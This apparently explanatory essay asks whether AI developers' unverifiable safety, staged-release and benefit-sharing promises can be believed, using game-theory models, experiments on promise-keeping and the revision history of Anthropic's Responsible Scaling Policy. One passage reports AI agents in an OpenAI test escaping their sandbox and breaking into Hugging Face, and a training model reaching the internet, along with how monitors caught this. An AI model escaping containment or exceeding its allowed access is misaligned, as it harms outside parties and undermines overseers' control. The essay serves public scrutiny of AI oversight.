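# Can AI developers' safety, staged-release and benefit-sharing promises be believed when outsiders cannot check them?

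## What AI developers promise, and what outsiders can and cannot check

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build large general-purpose AI models. They tell the public that safeguards are in place, that they will hold back dangerous models or release them in stages, and that everyone will share in the gains from the technology. Governments and customers rely on these statements when they decide how far to trust a company. Outsiders often cannot check the statements, because they do not see the training runs, most of the test results or the meetings in which executives decide on a release. The developer may also gain by not doing what it announced.

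A promise (or commitment) is a developer's public statement that it will or will not do something in the future. An assurance is a developer's public statement that something is already true, such as that a safeguard is in place. Either is unverifiable if outsiders do not have enough access to determine whether it is true. An unverifiable promise can still be credible, meaning outsiders have good reason to expect the developer to keep it, given the incentives the developer will have when the promise falls due.

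### Chronology

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in the spring of 2018. Clark (2018) described it as recent when testifying to Congress for the company on 18 April. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) for the benefit of all. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The principles OpenAI issued in 2026 omit the second promise, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, although the Charter was still on the company's website that June.

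On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments on safety testing, security and information sharing from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers then began publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 19 September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by mid-2024. Sixteen companies agreed to write such frameworks in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024.

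On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". The first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

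### Four kinds of statement

Assurances about safeguards are the most common. OpenAI wrote in its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), "We now monitor frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings". Outsiders can try the public product, but they cannot see which settings fall outside "most", how often the monitors miss something or how quickly anyone acts on an alert.

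OpenAI has offered some evidence that its monitoring works. In July 2026 AI agents in one of its tests escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new safeguards switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. These specific figures count for something, but OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test, and it already knew the details of the incident. A live case from September is somewhat better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert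 three minutes later. This account also comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have no list of the events that the monitors missed.

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes the general form of an if-then promise. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In the primer's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

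In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if two conditions are met. The company must have, or be about to have, a model that can either replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

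Outsiders can read such a policy, compare its versions and see whether a model has gone on sale, but they mostly cannot see whether its conditions have been met. The developer runs most of the tests, and the Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model that appears to lack a capability may show it once testers prompt it differently, train it further or give it more tools. A lax test can therefore fail to show that a condition has been met, even if nobody lies. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition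 about competitors holds, and outsiders will usually have less.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds (quoted in ITPro). As Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024) pointed out, each company was to define those thresholds itself. The company also measures its own model against them.

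Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, user group or function, with time for study between steps. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI described three stages (research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders) and spoke of "requiring a safety review to advance to the next stage". The public sees only the last stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an earlier essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI went further, saying it was important that efforts like its own submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

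Steps within the public stage are easier to follow. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. The size and date of that expansion are public, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish what Anthropic learned from the first group and what finding would have made it stop. Similarly, OpenAI says that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders can confirm that the model is not on sale, but they cannot tell whether the delay was for safety, commercial or technical reasons.

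Promises of shared benefits are the oldest of the four kinds and the vaguest. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune's (2026) year-by-year review of its mission statements. Outsiders can observe a lot, including prices, free services and donations. They can't see the company's intentions, but the wording is a bigger problem. It includes no amount, recipient or date, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. (OpenAI's later cap on its investors' profits was an exception because it included a number.) The promised gains also lie mostly in the future, so a company can repeat the promise for years before anyone asks it to share them.

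### Observing, proving and punishing a breach

If a developer breaks a promise, there are three separate questions: whether outsiders can observe the breach, whether a court could establish it, and whether anyone has the power to punish it.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major AI developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the finding a month later. The shortfall was therefore public, but because the agreement was voluntary, courts could not enforce it, regulators could not fine the developers, and the only available sanction was bad press.

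Proving that a company kept or broke a promise also requires wording specific enough to check. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that in the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) but did not say how the results would affect release decisions. The companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended" but did not say how they would decide this, so a company that publishes its weights on purpose keeps the promise whatever the model can do.

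A developer can sometimes drop a promise openly without breaching it. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, on the ground that the overall risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Anthropic announced the change and published the new text. It had always described the policy as voluntary and open to revision, and it says it had not yet faced the situation it was worried about, in which it would pause while less careful rivals pressed on. A judge would probably find nothing to enforce, even though people who had relied on the earlier promise could no longer do so.

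In other cases outsiders know of a lapse only because the developer disclosed it. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six. The lapse was small and the explanation is plausible. But if outsiders judge developers by their visible record, a company that audits itself and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither.

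Customers can punish a company by leaving, employees by resigning and journalists by writing about it, and they can all act on what they observe or merely suspect, without waiting for proof. A court, by contrast, can compel a company to hand over documents that no outsider has seen, but somebody must first have legal grounds to bring the case.

### When a developer has reason to keep its word

Outsiders' inability to check these promises matters because developers and the public do not always want the same thing. Their interests largely align, since a company gains nothing from a catastrophe, but they diverge over speed. A developer that releases a model early keeps most of the gain, including customers, investment and a lead over its rivals. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital's computers or make a weapon, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Basu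 relays a Reuters report that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, which would benefit shareholders, and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which everyone would bear. Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

A simple condition captures what the developer weighs when a promise falls due. Let g be the gain from breaking the promise, p the chance that outsiders find out, L the loss to the developer if they do, and m the developer's own reluctance to break its word, expressed in money. The developer keeps the promise if

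g ≤ pL + m

The gain g includes the revenue from an earlier release and whatever the developer saves by leaving out a safeguard. Real figures for g are scarce. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, a large expense for a company of that size. A developer could save part of such an expense by quietly monitoring less, and its customers might never notice. The loss L includes departing customers and staff, fines, damages and stricter regulation. The reluctance m is large if the company's leaders care about safety for its own sake and near zero if they don't.

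In an invented example, a developer has promised to hold a model back, and breaking the promise would earn it g = $2bn. Outsiders would find out with probability p = 0.2, discovery would cost the developer L = $5bn, and it has no scruples, so m = 0. The expected loss pL is 0.2 × $5bn = $1bn, which is less than the $2bn gain, so the developer breaks the promise. If an outside evaluator (a person or body that tests the models or checks the developer's conduct without being its employee) raises p to 0.5, the expected loss becomes $2.5bn and the developer keeps the promise, though it still has no scruples. The threshold is p = (g − m)/L, which is 0.4 in this example. Scruples could also make the developer keep its promise without an evaluator. At the original p = 0.2, a reluctance worth $1bn is just enough.

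Reputation and law affect L, verification affects p, and competition affects g. If a rival's progress raises the value of an early release from $2bn to $3bn, the developer that kept its promise at p = 0.5 now breaks it, even though its character and oversight have not changed. Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer promising to pause on its own, saying that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would fall behind. Verification alone cannot stop a developer whose g is greater than L + m, because p cannot exceed 1. Such a developer will break its promise even when it is certain that everyone will find out. Inspectors are of little use if the company loses almost nothing when it is found out, which was roughly the UK government's position with its early-access agreement.

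The condition simplifies by treating the developer as a single decision-maker who counts everything in money, whereas real companies contain factions. The p and L that matter are also the developer's own estimates, so executives who underrate the chance of discovery will break promises that better-informed executives would have kept. Outsiders have to guess all four terms, and they know least about m. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with a large m, but it fits a small m and a large L equally well, because the company made it within months of the Hugging Face break-in, when another accident would have been unusually damaging.

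## Why a statement alone tells outsiders little

A developer can publish the same promise whether or not it intends to keep it. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds no one, and it concerns something the listener cannot check. Whether the listener can learn anything from cheap talk depends on what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

### Careful and careless developers

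Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Each developer knows its own type, but the public does not. The public has to decide whether to trust a developer, for instance by buying its products and leaving it unregulated. Trusting a careful developer is worth 3 to the public, trusting a careless one is worth −7, and withholding trust is worth 0. If q is the chance that the developer is careful, trusting it is at least as good as withholding trust when 3q − 7(1 − q) ≥ 0, or q ≥ 0.7. Here q is only 0.5, so the public withholds its trust.

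The developer now announces, "our model is safe". A careful developer says this because it is true and because it wants to be trusted. A careless developer wants trust just as much, and the sentence is free, so it says the same thing. The chance that a developer making the announcement is careful is therefore

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

which is what it was before anyone spoke. The public would not gain by simply deciding to believe the announcement, because it would then trust every developer and lose 2 on average. The careful developer also loses, since it deserves trust and has no words that would earn it. It would need to do something that a careless developer would find too expensive to copy, or to admit an auditor whose findings could move the 0.5.

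*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a similar example about hiring. An employer wants to give a demanding job only to an able applicant, and thinks the applicant is as likely to be able as not. If she would want the job whatever her ability, her claim to be able tells the employer nothing. If she would be miserable in the job unless she were able, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. Similarly, a developer that would be ruined by releasing an unsafe model has no reason to lie about the model's safety. Its word becomes less useful as more of the harm falls on other people.

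The 0.5 also assumes that every careless developer is willing to claim safety. If only a share s of them are, the chance that a developer claiming safety is careful rises to 1/(1 + s). This chance reaches 0.7, enough to persuade the public, when s is 3/7, so at least 57% of careless developers would have to be unwilling to make the claim.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies and argues that explicit ethical commitments cannot signal ethical intent on their own. They work as signals only if they reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and whether they do depends partly on how easily a company can fake them. Rosenstock also warns against assuming that every misleading signal is deliberate. A careless developer may believe that its model is safe because it never checked carefully. Reluctance to lie would not stop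 that developer from saying so, and s stays close to 1.

### What a biased speaker can still convey

Developers and the public usually want similar but not identical things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much a speaker can convey in that situation. In the standard worked case, the sender (here the developer) observes a state t, which can stand for how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It sends a message, and the receiver (here the public) chooses an action a, which can stand for how much freedom to allow, from 0 (the model stays locked away) to 1 (anyone can use it for anything). The public wants a to equal t, while the developer wants it to equal t + b, where b is the gap between their preferences. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and its own ideal.

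The gap between the freedom a developer wants for its model and what a fully informed public would grant is b. It is positive because much of the harm from a release falls on others, and it probably grows as competition gets fiercer. It is related to g, the gain from breaking a promise, but describes a standing disagreement rather than a single decision.

Suppose b is 1/20 and the developer announces an exact figure. If the public believed the figure, a developer with t = 0.60 would claim 0.65. If the public learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would claim 0.70, and a larger discount would only lead to a larger exaggeration. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better given what the other is doing, the sender (here, the developer) reports only which of several intervals t falls in.

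The length of the intervals follows from the developer's temptation to exaggerate. When the public hears that t lies in some interval, it chooses the midpoint. A developer sitting exactly on the boundary between two intervals has to be indifferent between the two midpoints, because otherwise developers close to the boundary would misreport. This requires each interval to be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, then N intervals fill the scale when

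Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

At b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the developer can convey at most three. The lowest has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the boundaries fall at 0.133 and 0.467. If the three messages are "unsafe", "fairly safe" and "safe", the public responds by granting freedom of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733 respectively. A developer with t = 0.40 wants 0.45. Saying "fairly safe" gives it 0.15 too little, but saying "safe", the only exaggeration available, would give it 0.283 too much, so it tells the truth.

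At b = 1/4, even two intervals are impossible, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/4 equals 1 and the condition requires less than 1. Every developer then sends the same message, and the public ignores it and chooses 0.5. Talk can therefore become worthless even when interests are not opposed, since in this example the developer wants only a quarter of the scale more freedom than the public would give it.

In the model, an honest developer has a reason to use vague wording, because the public can believe "fairly safe" in cases where it could not believe "0.40". Vague wording can also be quite informative. At b = 1/20, the three messages reduce the public's expected squared error by about four fifths, from 0.083 to 0.016. The public learns more from "unsafe", which covers 13% of the scale, than from "safe", which covers 53%.

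Companies also have other reasons to be vague, as the promises of shared benefits show. Outsiders cannot tell from the wording whether a company is vague because precise claims would not be believed or because it wants to be able to back out later. The model also assumes that the public knows b, but real outsiders have to guess it.

Crawford and Sobel found that a sender who has not yet learned the facts would, like the receiver, prefer the equilibrium in which messages are most informative. A developer that does not yet know how safe its next model will be is therefore worse off when its statements convey little information, which gives it a reason to want claims it can prove.

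### When silence counts as bad news

When claims can be proved, the result is nearly the opposite. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk tradition with one in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Grossman and Milgrom each began this second tradition in 1981.

Suppose that every developer has a safety score from 1 to 5, that all five scores are equally common, and that a developer can prove its score at no cost. If nobody disclosed, the public would assume the average, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The average among the silent developers would fall to 2, so those with a 3 would publish too. That average would then fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and the public would correctly read silence as the worst score. The public's suspicion of silence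 would be enough to make the other developers disclose, even without a law requiring it.

The argument needs several conditions, and most of them fail at least partly for AI developers.

| What the argument needs | Whether it holds for AI developers |
|---|---|
| The developer can prove its result | Rarely. It runs most of the tests itself, and outsiders see its summary of them. |
| The public knows that the developer has a result | Often not. The developer may have skipped the test, or used one too weak to show anything. |
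| Proof costs nothing | No. Details of a dangerous capability can help attackers, and details of a safeguard can help people get around it. Rivals read them as well. |
| The developer always wants the public to believe the same thing | Mostly true of safety. It is not true of capability, which attracts investors and worries regulators. |
| The public notices silence and thinks worse of it | Partly. Specialists may do so, but most customers never see the reports. |

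To see why the second condition matters, suppose that half of developers have never run the test, for reasons unrelated to how they would have scored. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass as untested. The public's best estimate of how a silent developer would score is about 2.6, so those with a 3 or more still publish. A developer that expects a bad result may also do better by not running the test. It would help if developers had to say which tests they had run, even without the results, because those with a score could no longer pass as untested.

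OpenAI has said that it monitors "most" of its deployments but has not given a percentage. If it could easily prove the percentage, readers would be right to suspect a low one. But outsiders could not verify the number, and OpenAI may have good security reasons for not describing the gaps, so the omission is only weak evidence that the percentage is low. Anthropic has admitted that it finished some evaluations three days late. This admission would do it no harm if the public assumed something worse about companies that publish nothing.

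### One statement, several audiences

A developer's public statements reach both investors, who pay more for a developer with a powerful model, and regulators, who are likely to impose tighter controls on one. If the developer were talking to only one of these audiences, it would like to tell investors that its model is powerful, or regulators that it is modest, whatever the model can do. Neither audience would then have reason to believe the claim.

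*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a speaker who would lie to either audience alone may tell the truth when both are listening. Suppose a developer describes its model publicly to investors and regulators. If the model is powerful, saying so rather than calling it modest gains the developer 5 from investors and loses it 3 through tighter regulation, so honesty leaves it 2 better off. If the model is modest, honesty loses it 3 with investors and gains it 5 with regulators, again leaving it 2 better off. Although the developer would privately tell investors that the model is powerful and regulators that it is modest, it is honest in public either way. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that has opposite reasons to misstate its profits, because it wants a high credit rating from bond-raters and low wage demands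 from its union.

Investors and regulators together keep a developer honest only if its temptation to exaggerate a model's power to investors roughly balances its temptation to understate it to regulators. If admitting that a model is modest loses the developer 8 units of payoff with investors and still gains it only 5 with regulators, it will call every model powerful, and outsiders will learn nothing from the claim. The present situation is probably closer to this, because valuations are in the trillions of dollars and many safety commitments are voluntary.

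Having several audiences does much less to make claims about safeguards credible than claims about capabilities. Investors, customers and regulators all respond well to hearing that a model is safe, so adding more of them only gives a developer more reason to say it. Warnings are a mixed case, because a statement that seems to go against the developer's interest may serve that interest with another audience. When OpenAI said that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, regulators could see a cautious company and investors could see a company with a stronger model in reserve.

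A second audience can also make a speaker less honest than it would be in private. A developer may tell a regulator about a security weakness, because both want to prevent an attack, but deny it in public, because customers would leave. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less honest if the subject will read it. *Lobbying with two audiences* extends the analysis to claims the speaker can prove. Mutual discipline then disappears, and it becomes possible for a speaker to reveal everything to each audience privately but not to both together. This supports confidential disclosure to regulators, although everyone else then has to trust the regulator.

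### Promises and lies in the laboratory

The models above mostly assume that people lie whenever they gain from it. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. In the condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ pL + m, many people have an m above zero, and experiments give some idea of how large it is.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a trust game once. In one version, player A could stay out, which gave each player $7, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and have a die rolled, which gave A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If A trusted B and got nothing, A could not tell whether B had been selfish or the die roll had been unlucky. Before A decided, B could send A a non-binding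 written message.

This version closely resembles the example of the careful and careless developers. A cooperative B was worth $10 to A on average, so trusting B rather than taking the $7 made sense only if the chance of cooperation was at least 70%. Of the 49 Bs who could send messages, 24 cooperated, or about half. Of the 24 who promised to cooperate, 20 did so (83%), compared with 4 of the 25 who made no promise (16%). After a promise, the chance of cooperation was therefore above the 70% A needed, whereas cheap-talk theory predicts that a promise should not change the odds.

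Some of that gap must exist because people who already meant to cooperate were probably more likely to say so. But allowing messages also raised the overall rate of cooperation, from 25% to 49% in this version and from 44% to 67% in another where staying out paid $5. B gained $4 by breaking the promise, and L was close to zero because there was only one round and A had no way to retaliate. So most Bs who promised behaved as if m was at least $4, although this includes ordinary generosity, which led some Bs to cooperate when no messages were possible. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about letting down someone who expects them to cooperate.

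In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because of the other person's expectations or because of the promise itself. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, and most promised to be generous if chance put them in charge of the money. The experimenter then chose one person in each pair to decide and gave half of these deciders a new partner. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised their new partner. The partners did not know, so the switch did not affect their expectations.

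Deciders who had made a promise and kept their original partner were generous 73% of the time. When they were switched to a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else, they were generous 54% of the time, about the same as when the new partner had received no promise (52%). The deciders understood that the new partners expected generosity, but they did not treat another person's promise as binding on themselves. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word.

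AI companies make their decisions in groups, and in one experiment people who talked in a group first lied more often than people who reported alone. Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018), in *I Lie?*, showed 273 people in Munich a video of a die roll and paid them according to the number they reported. The experimenters could see every lie but did not punish any. In the first round everyone reported alone, and between 31% and 41% lied, depending on the treatment. In the second round, 61.5% of those who again reported alone lied. Others first chatted in groups of three. Of these, 89.7% lied when all three members had to report the same number to be paid, and 86.3% lied when each member was paid separately.

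Most members lied after the chat even in groups where all three had reported truthfully in the first round, although some of them had seen the best-paying number in that round and so had nothing to gain from lying. Assistants who read the chats for Kocher and colleagues found arguments for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and arguments for honesty in only 19. After the experiment, group members also thought lying was much more common among other people than they had thought before.

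Putting these lying rates into the earlier formula gives a rough illustration. If careless developers claimed safety as often as lone participants lied in the second round (s = 0.615), a claim of safety would raise the chance that the developer was careful from 0.5 to 0.62. At the rate for groups with shared pay (s = 0.897), the chance would rise only to 0.53. Neither reaches 0.7, although the lower rates from the first round would just about have reached it.

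### From students to companies

The experiments show that m is real and that an unverifiable promise can therefore carry information. They give much less evidence of how large m is in a company deciding whether to release a model. A student who gives up $4 to keep a promise may not give up $400, and the developer in the earlier example stood to gain $2bn. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found that as the cost of misreporting becomes small, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk. A fixed reluctance to break promises therefore protects the public less as the stakes grow.

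Vanberg's result also suggests that a promise may lose force if the people who made it leave before it falls due. OpenAI's Charter dates from 2018, and the executives, staff and investors who decide whether to follow it years later may not be the people who wrote it. If they behave like Vanberg's switched deciders, they will know what the public was told to expect but feel little obligation to deliver it. New owners may feel even less, since they may have bought their shares without ever promising the public anything. The promises in the experiment were also made to a particular person, unlike a company's promise to "humanity".

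Vanberg's experiment may understate how much inherited promises bind a new executive. Its deciders had no connection with the strangers whose promises they inherited, whereas a new executive joins an organisation with a name, a culture and colleagues who may remember what it said. Some employees probably join a company because of its promises and would object if it broke them. A new executive can also repeat an old promise personally. On Vanberg's evidence, outsiders have somewhat more reason to rely on a promise the current leadership has made itself than on one it inherited.

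## Why a sincere promise may be dropped when it falls due

A developer can make a promise sincerely and still drop it when it falls due, because its incentives have changed by then. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

### How good plans unravel

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that even a well-meaning government has this problem. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. Once people have moved in, paying for dams is better than letting the houses flood, so the government pays. People can foresee this, so they build. Patents work similarly. A government promises them to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. The government's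 aims stay the same, and it learns nothing it could not have predicted. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by binding itself to a rule than by choosing what looks best at each moment.

The developer in the earlier example is in the same position as the government that promised patents. Suppose that being believed is worth $3bn to it, in customers, recruits and lighter regulation, and that holding back its model will later cost it $2bn. Making and keeping the promise would then leave it $1bn better off than making no promise. But by the time the promise falls due, the developer already has the $3bn. Releasing the model would gain it $2bn, while the expected loss from discovery is only $1bn if outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, so it releases the model. Outsiders who can work this out in advance will not believe the promise, so the developer misses the $1bn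 it could have gained if it had been unable to break it.

The usual test for such promises, from Selten (1975), is whether keeping the promise would be the best choice when it falls due. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this test to promises between states, but notes that people may in practice believe promises that fail it. In the earlier example, the developer's promise passes the test once the outside evaluator has raised p to 0.5.

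Suppose the model turns out to be more valuable than expected, and g rises from $2bn to $10bn while p stays at 0.5 and L at $5bn. The promise fails once g exceeds the expected loss of $2.5bn, which is 25% above its starting value. At $10bn, the developer would break the promise even if discovery were certain. To restore the promise, L would have to rise to $20bn, or the developer would need a reluctance m worth $7.5bn.

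A developer that foresaw the rise in g should have known it would not keep its promise. Failing to foresee the rise was an honest mistake, but outsiders are equally exposed in both cases.

### Growing power and changing aims

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties beyond the ordinary temptation to break a promise.

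One reason is the "power shift problem". Costs that look heavy today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to show restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise.

This applies to companies mainly when the penalty is a fixed sum. A $50bn company might fear for its survival if it lost $5bn, a tenth of its value, but the same loss is less than 0.4% of the value of a $1.3 trillion company. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Penalties that grow with the company remain a better deterrent. If a scandal took 2% off that valuation, shareholders would lose $26bn, and even a 50% chance of that loss would outweigh a $10bn gain.

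Unlike states, companies are also subject to a government that can fine them or shut them down, so the extreme case, in which the promiser outgrows everyone who could punish it, is a more distant worry. But Patell and Guest point out that states hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which works only if there will be later chances to retaliate. A developer that expects its next model to decide the race between AI companies has a similar reason to ignore what its customers and regulators might do afterwards.

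The other difficulty is the type shift problem. Models of signalling usually assume that the promiser's type stays fixed. But real officials leave office, and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach. Almost the same problem applies to companies. Suppose a developer's founders have a reluctance to break the promise worth $8bn, which is enough to make them keep it when g is $10bn. If outsiders see a one-in-three chance that leaders without this reluctance will have replaced the founders by the due date, the probability they can assign to the promise being kept is only two thirds.

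Anthropic's founders seem likely to stay in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as leaving them largely in control, through a special class of shares, for as long as enough of them remain. But he also counts roughly $800bn in commitments to buy computing power. The company will need enormous revenues to pay for this, so holding back a model will become more expensive even if the leaders' values do not change.

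The longer a promise must last, the more time a developer has to outgrow the penalties for breaking it or to replace the leaders who made it. A promise to hold back one model for three months leaves little time for either to happen. Patell and Guest note that a promise of restraint may also be short, since it may need to last only until the strategic situation changes. But a promise to share the gains from AGI may have to last through decades of growth and new leaders.

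### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so outsiders can see how its best-known promise changed. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

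The promise did include an exception, in a footnote to version 2, that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

The table lists the amendments that matter most for when Anthropic has to act and who can check it.

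| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now leads to more tests, where it used to trigger stricter safeguards automatically. |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one. |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to protect models at its third safety level (ASL-3) against theft by sophisticated insiders. |
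| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promises that depend on rivals, published goals and regular risk reports replace the general promise to pause. |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Anthropic clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and states that it may also pause in other circumstances. |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, can request outside reviews of the risk reports and approves the choice of reviewers. |
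| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic revises the threshold for automated research again and shares fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff. |

Some of these changes came just before the old rule would have applied. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was applying the ASL-3 standard to a model for the first time. Eight days earlier, it had exempted itself from guarding against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but a company that could not meet its own standard in time might have made the same change.

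In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer show that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan is more modest and includes ambitious security research, better records of its internal AI development and reviews by outsiders. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets are "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

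Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first, described earlier, is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models, and this promise lapses once the company no longer believes its lead is significant. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models or will soon have them can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic promises to delay until it matches them. If a competitor uses a better safeguard at comparable cost, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to adopt it, but not necessarily a delay.

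These promises do not cover a close race with a careless competitor, which is when Anthropic would lose most by pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and called this a clarification. Anthropic could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

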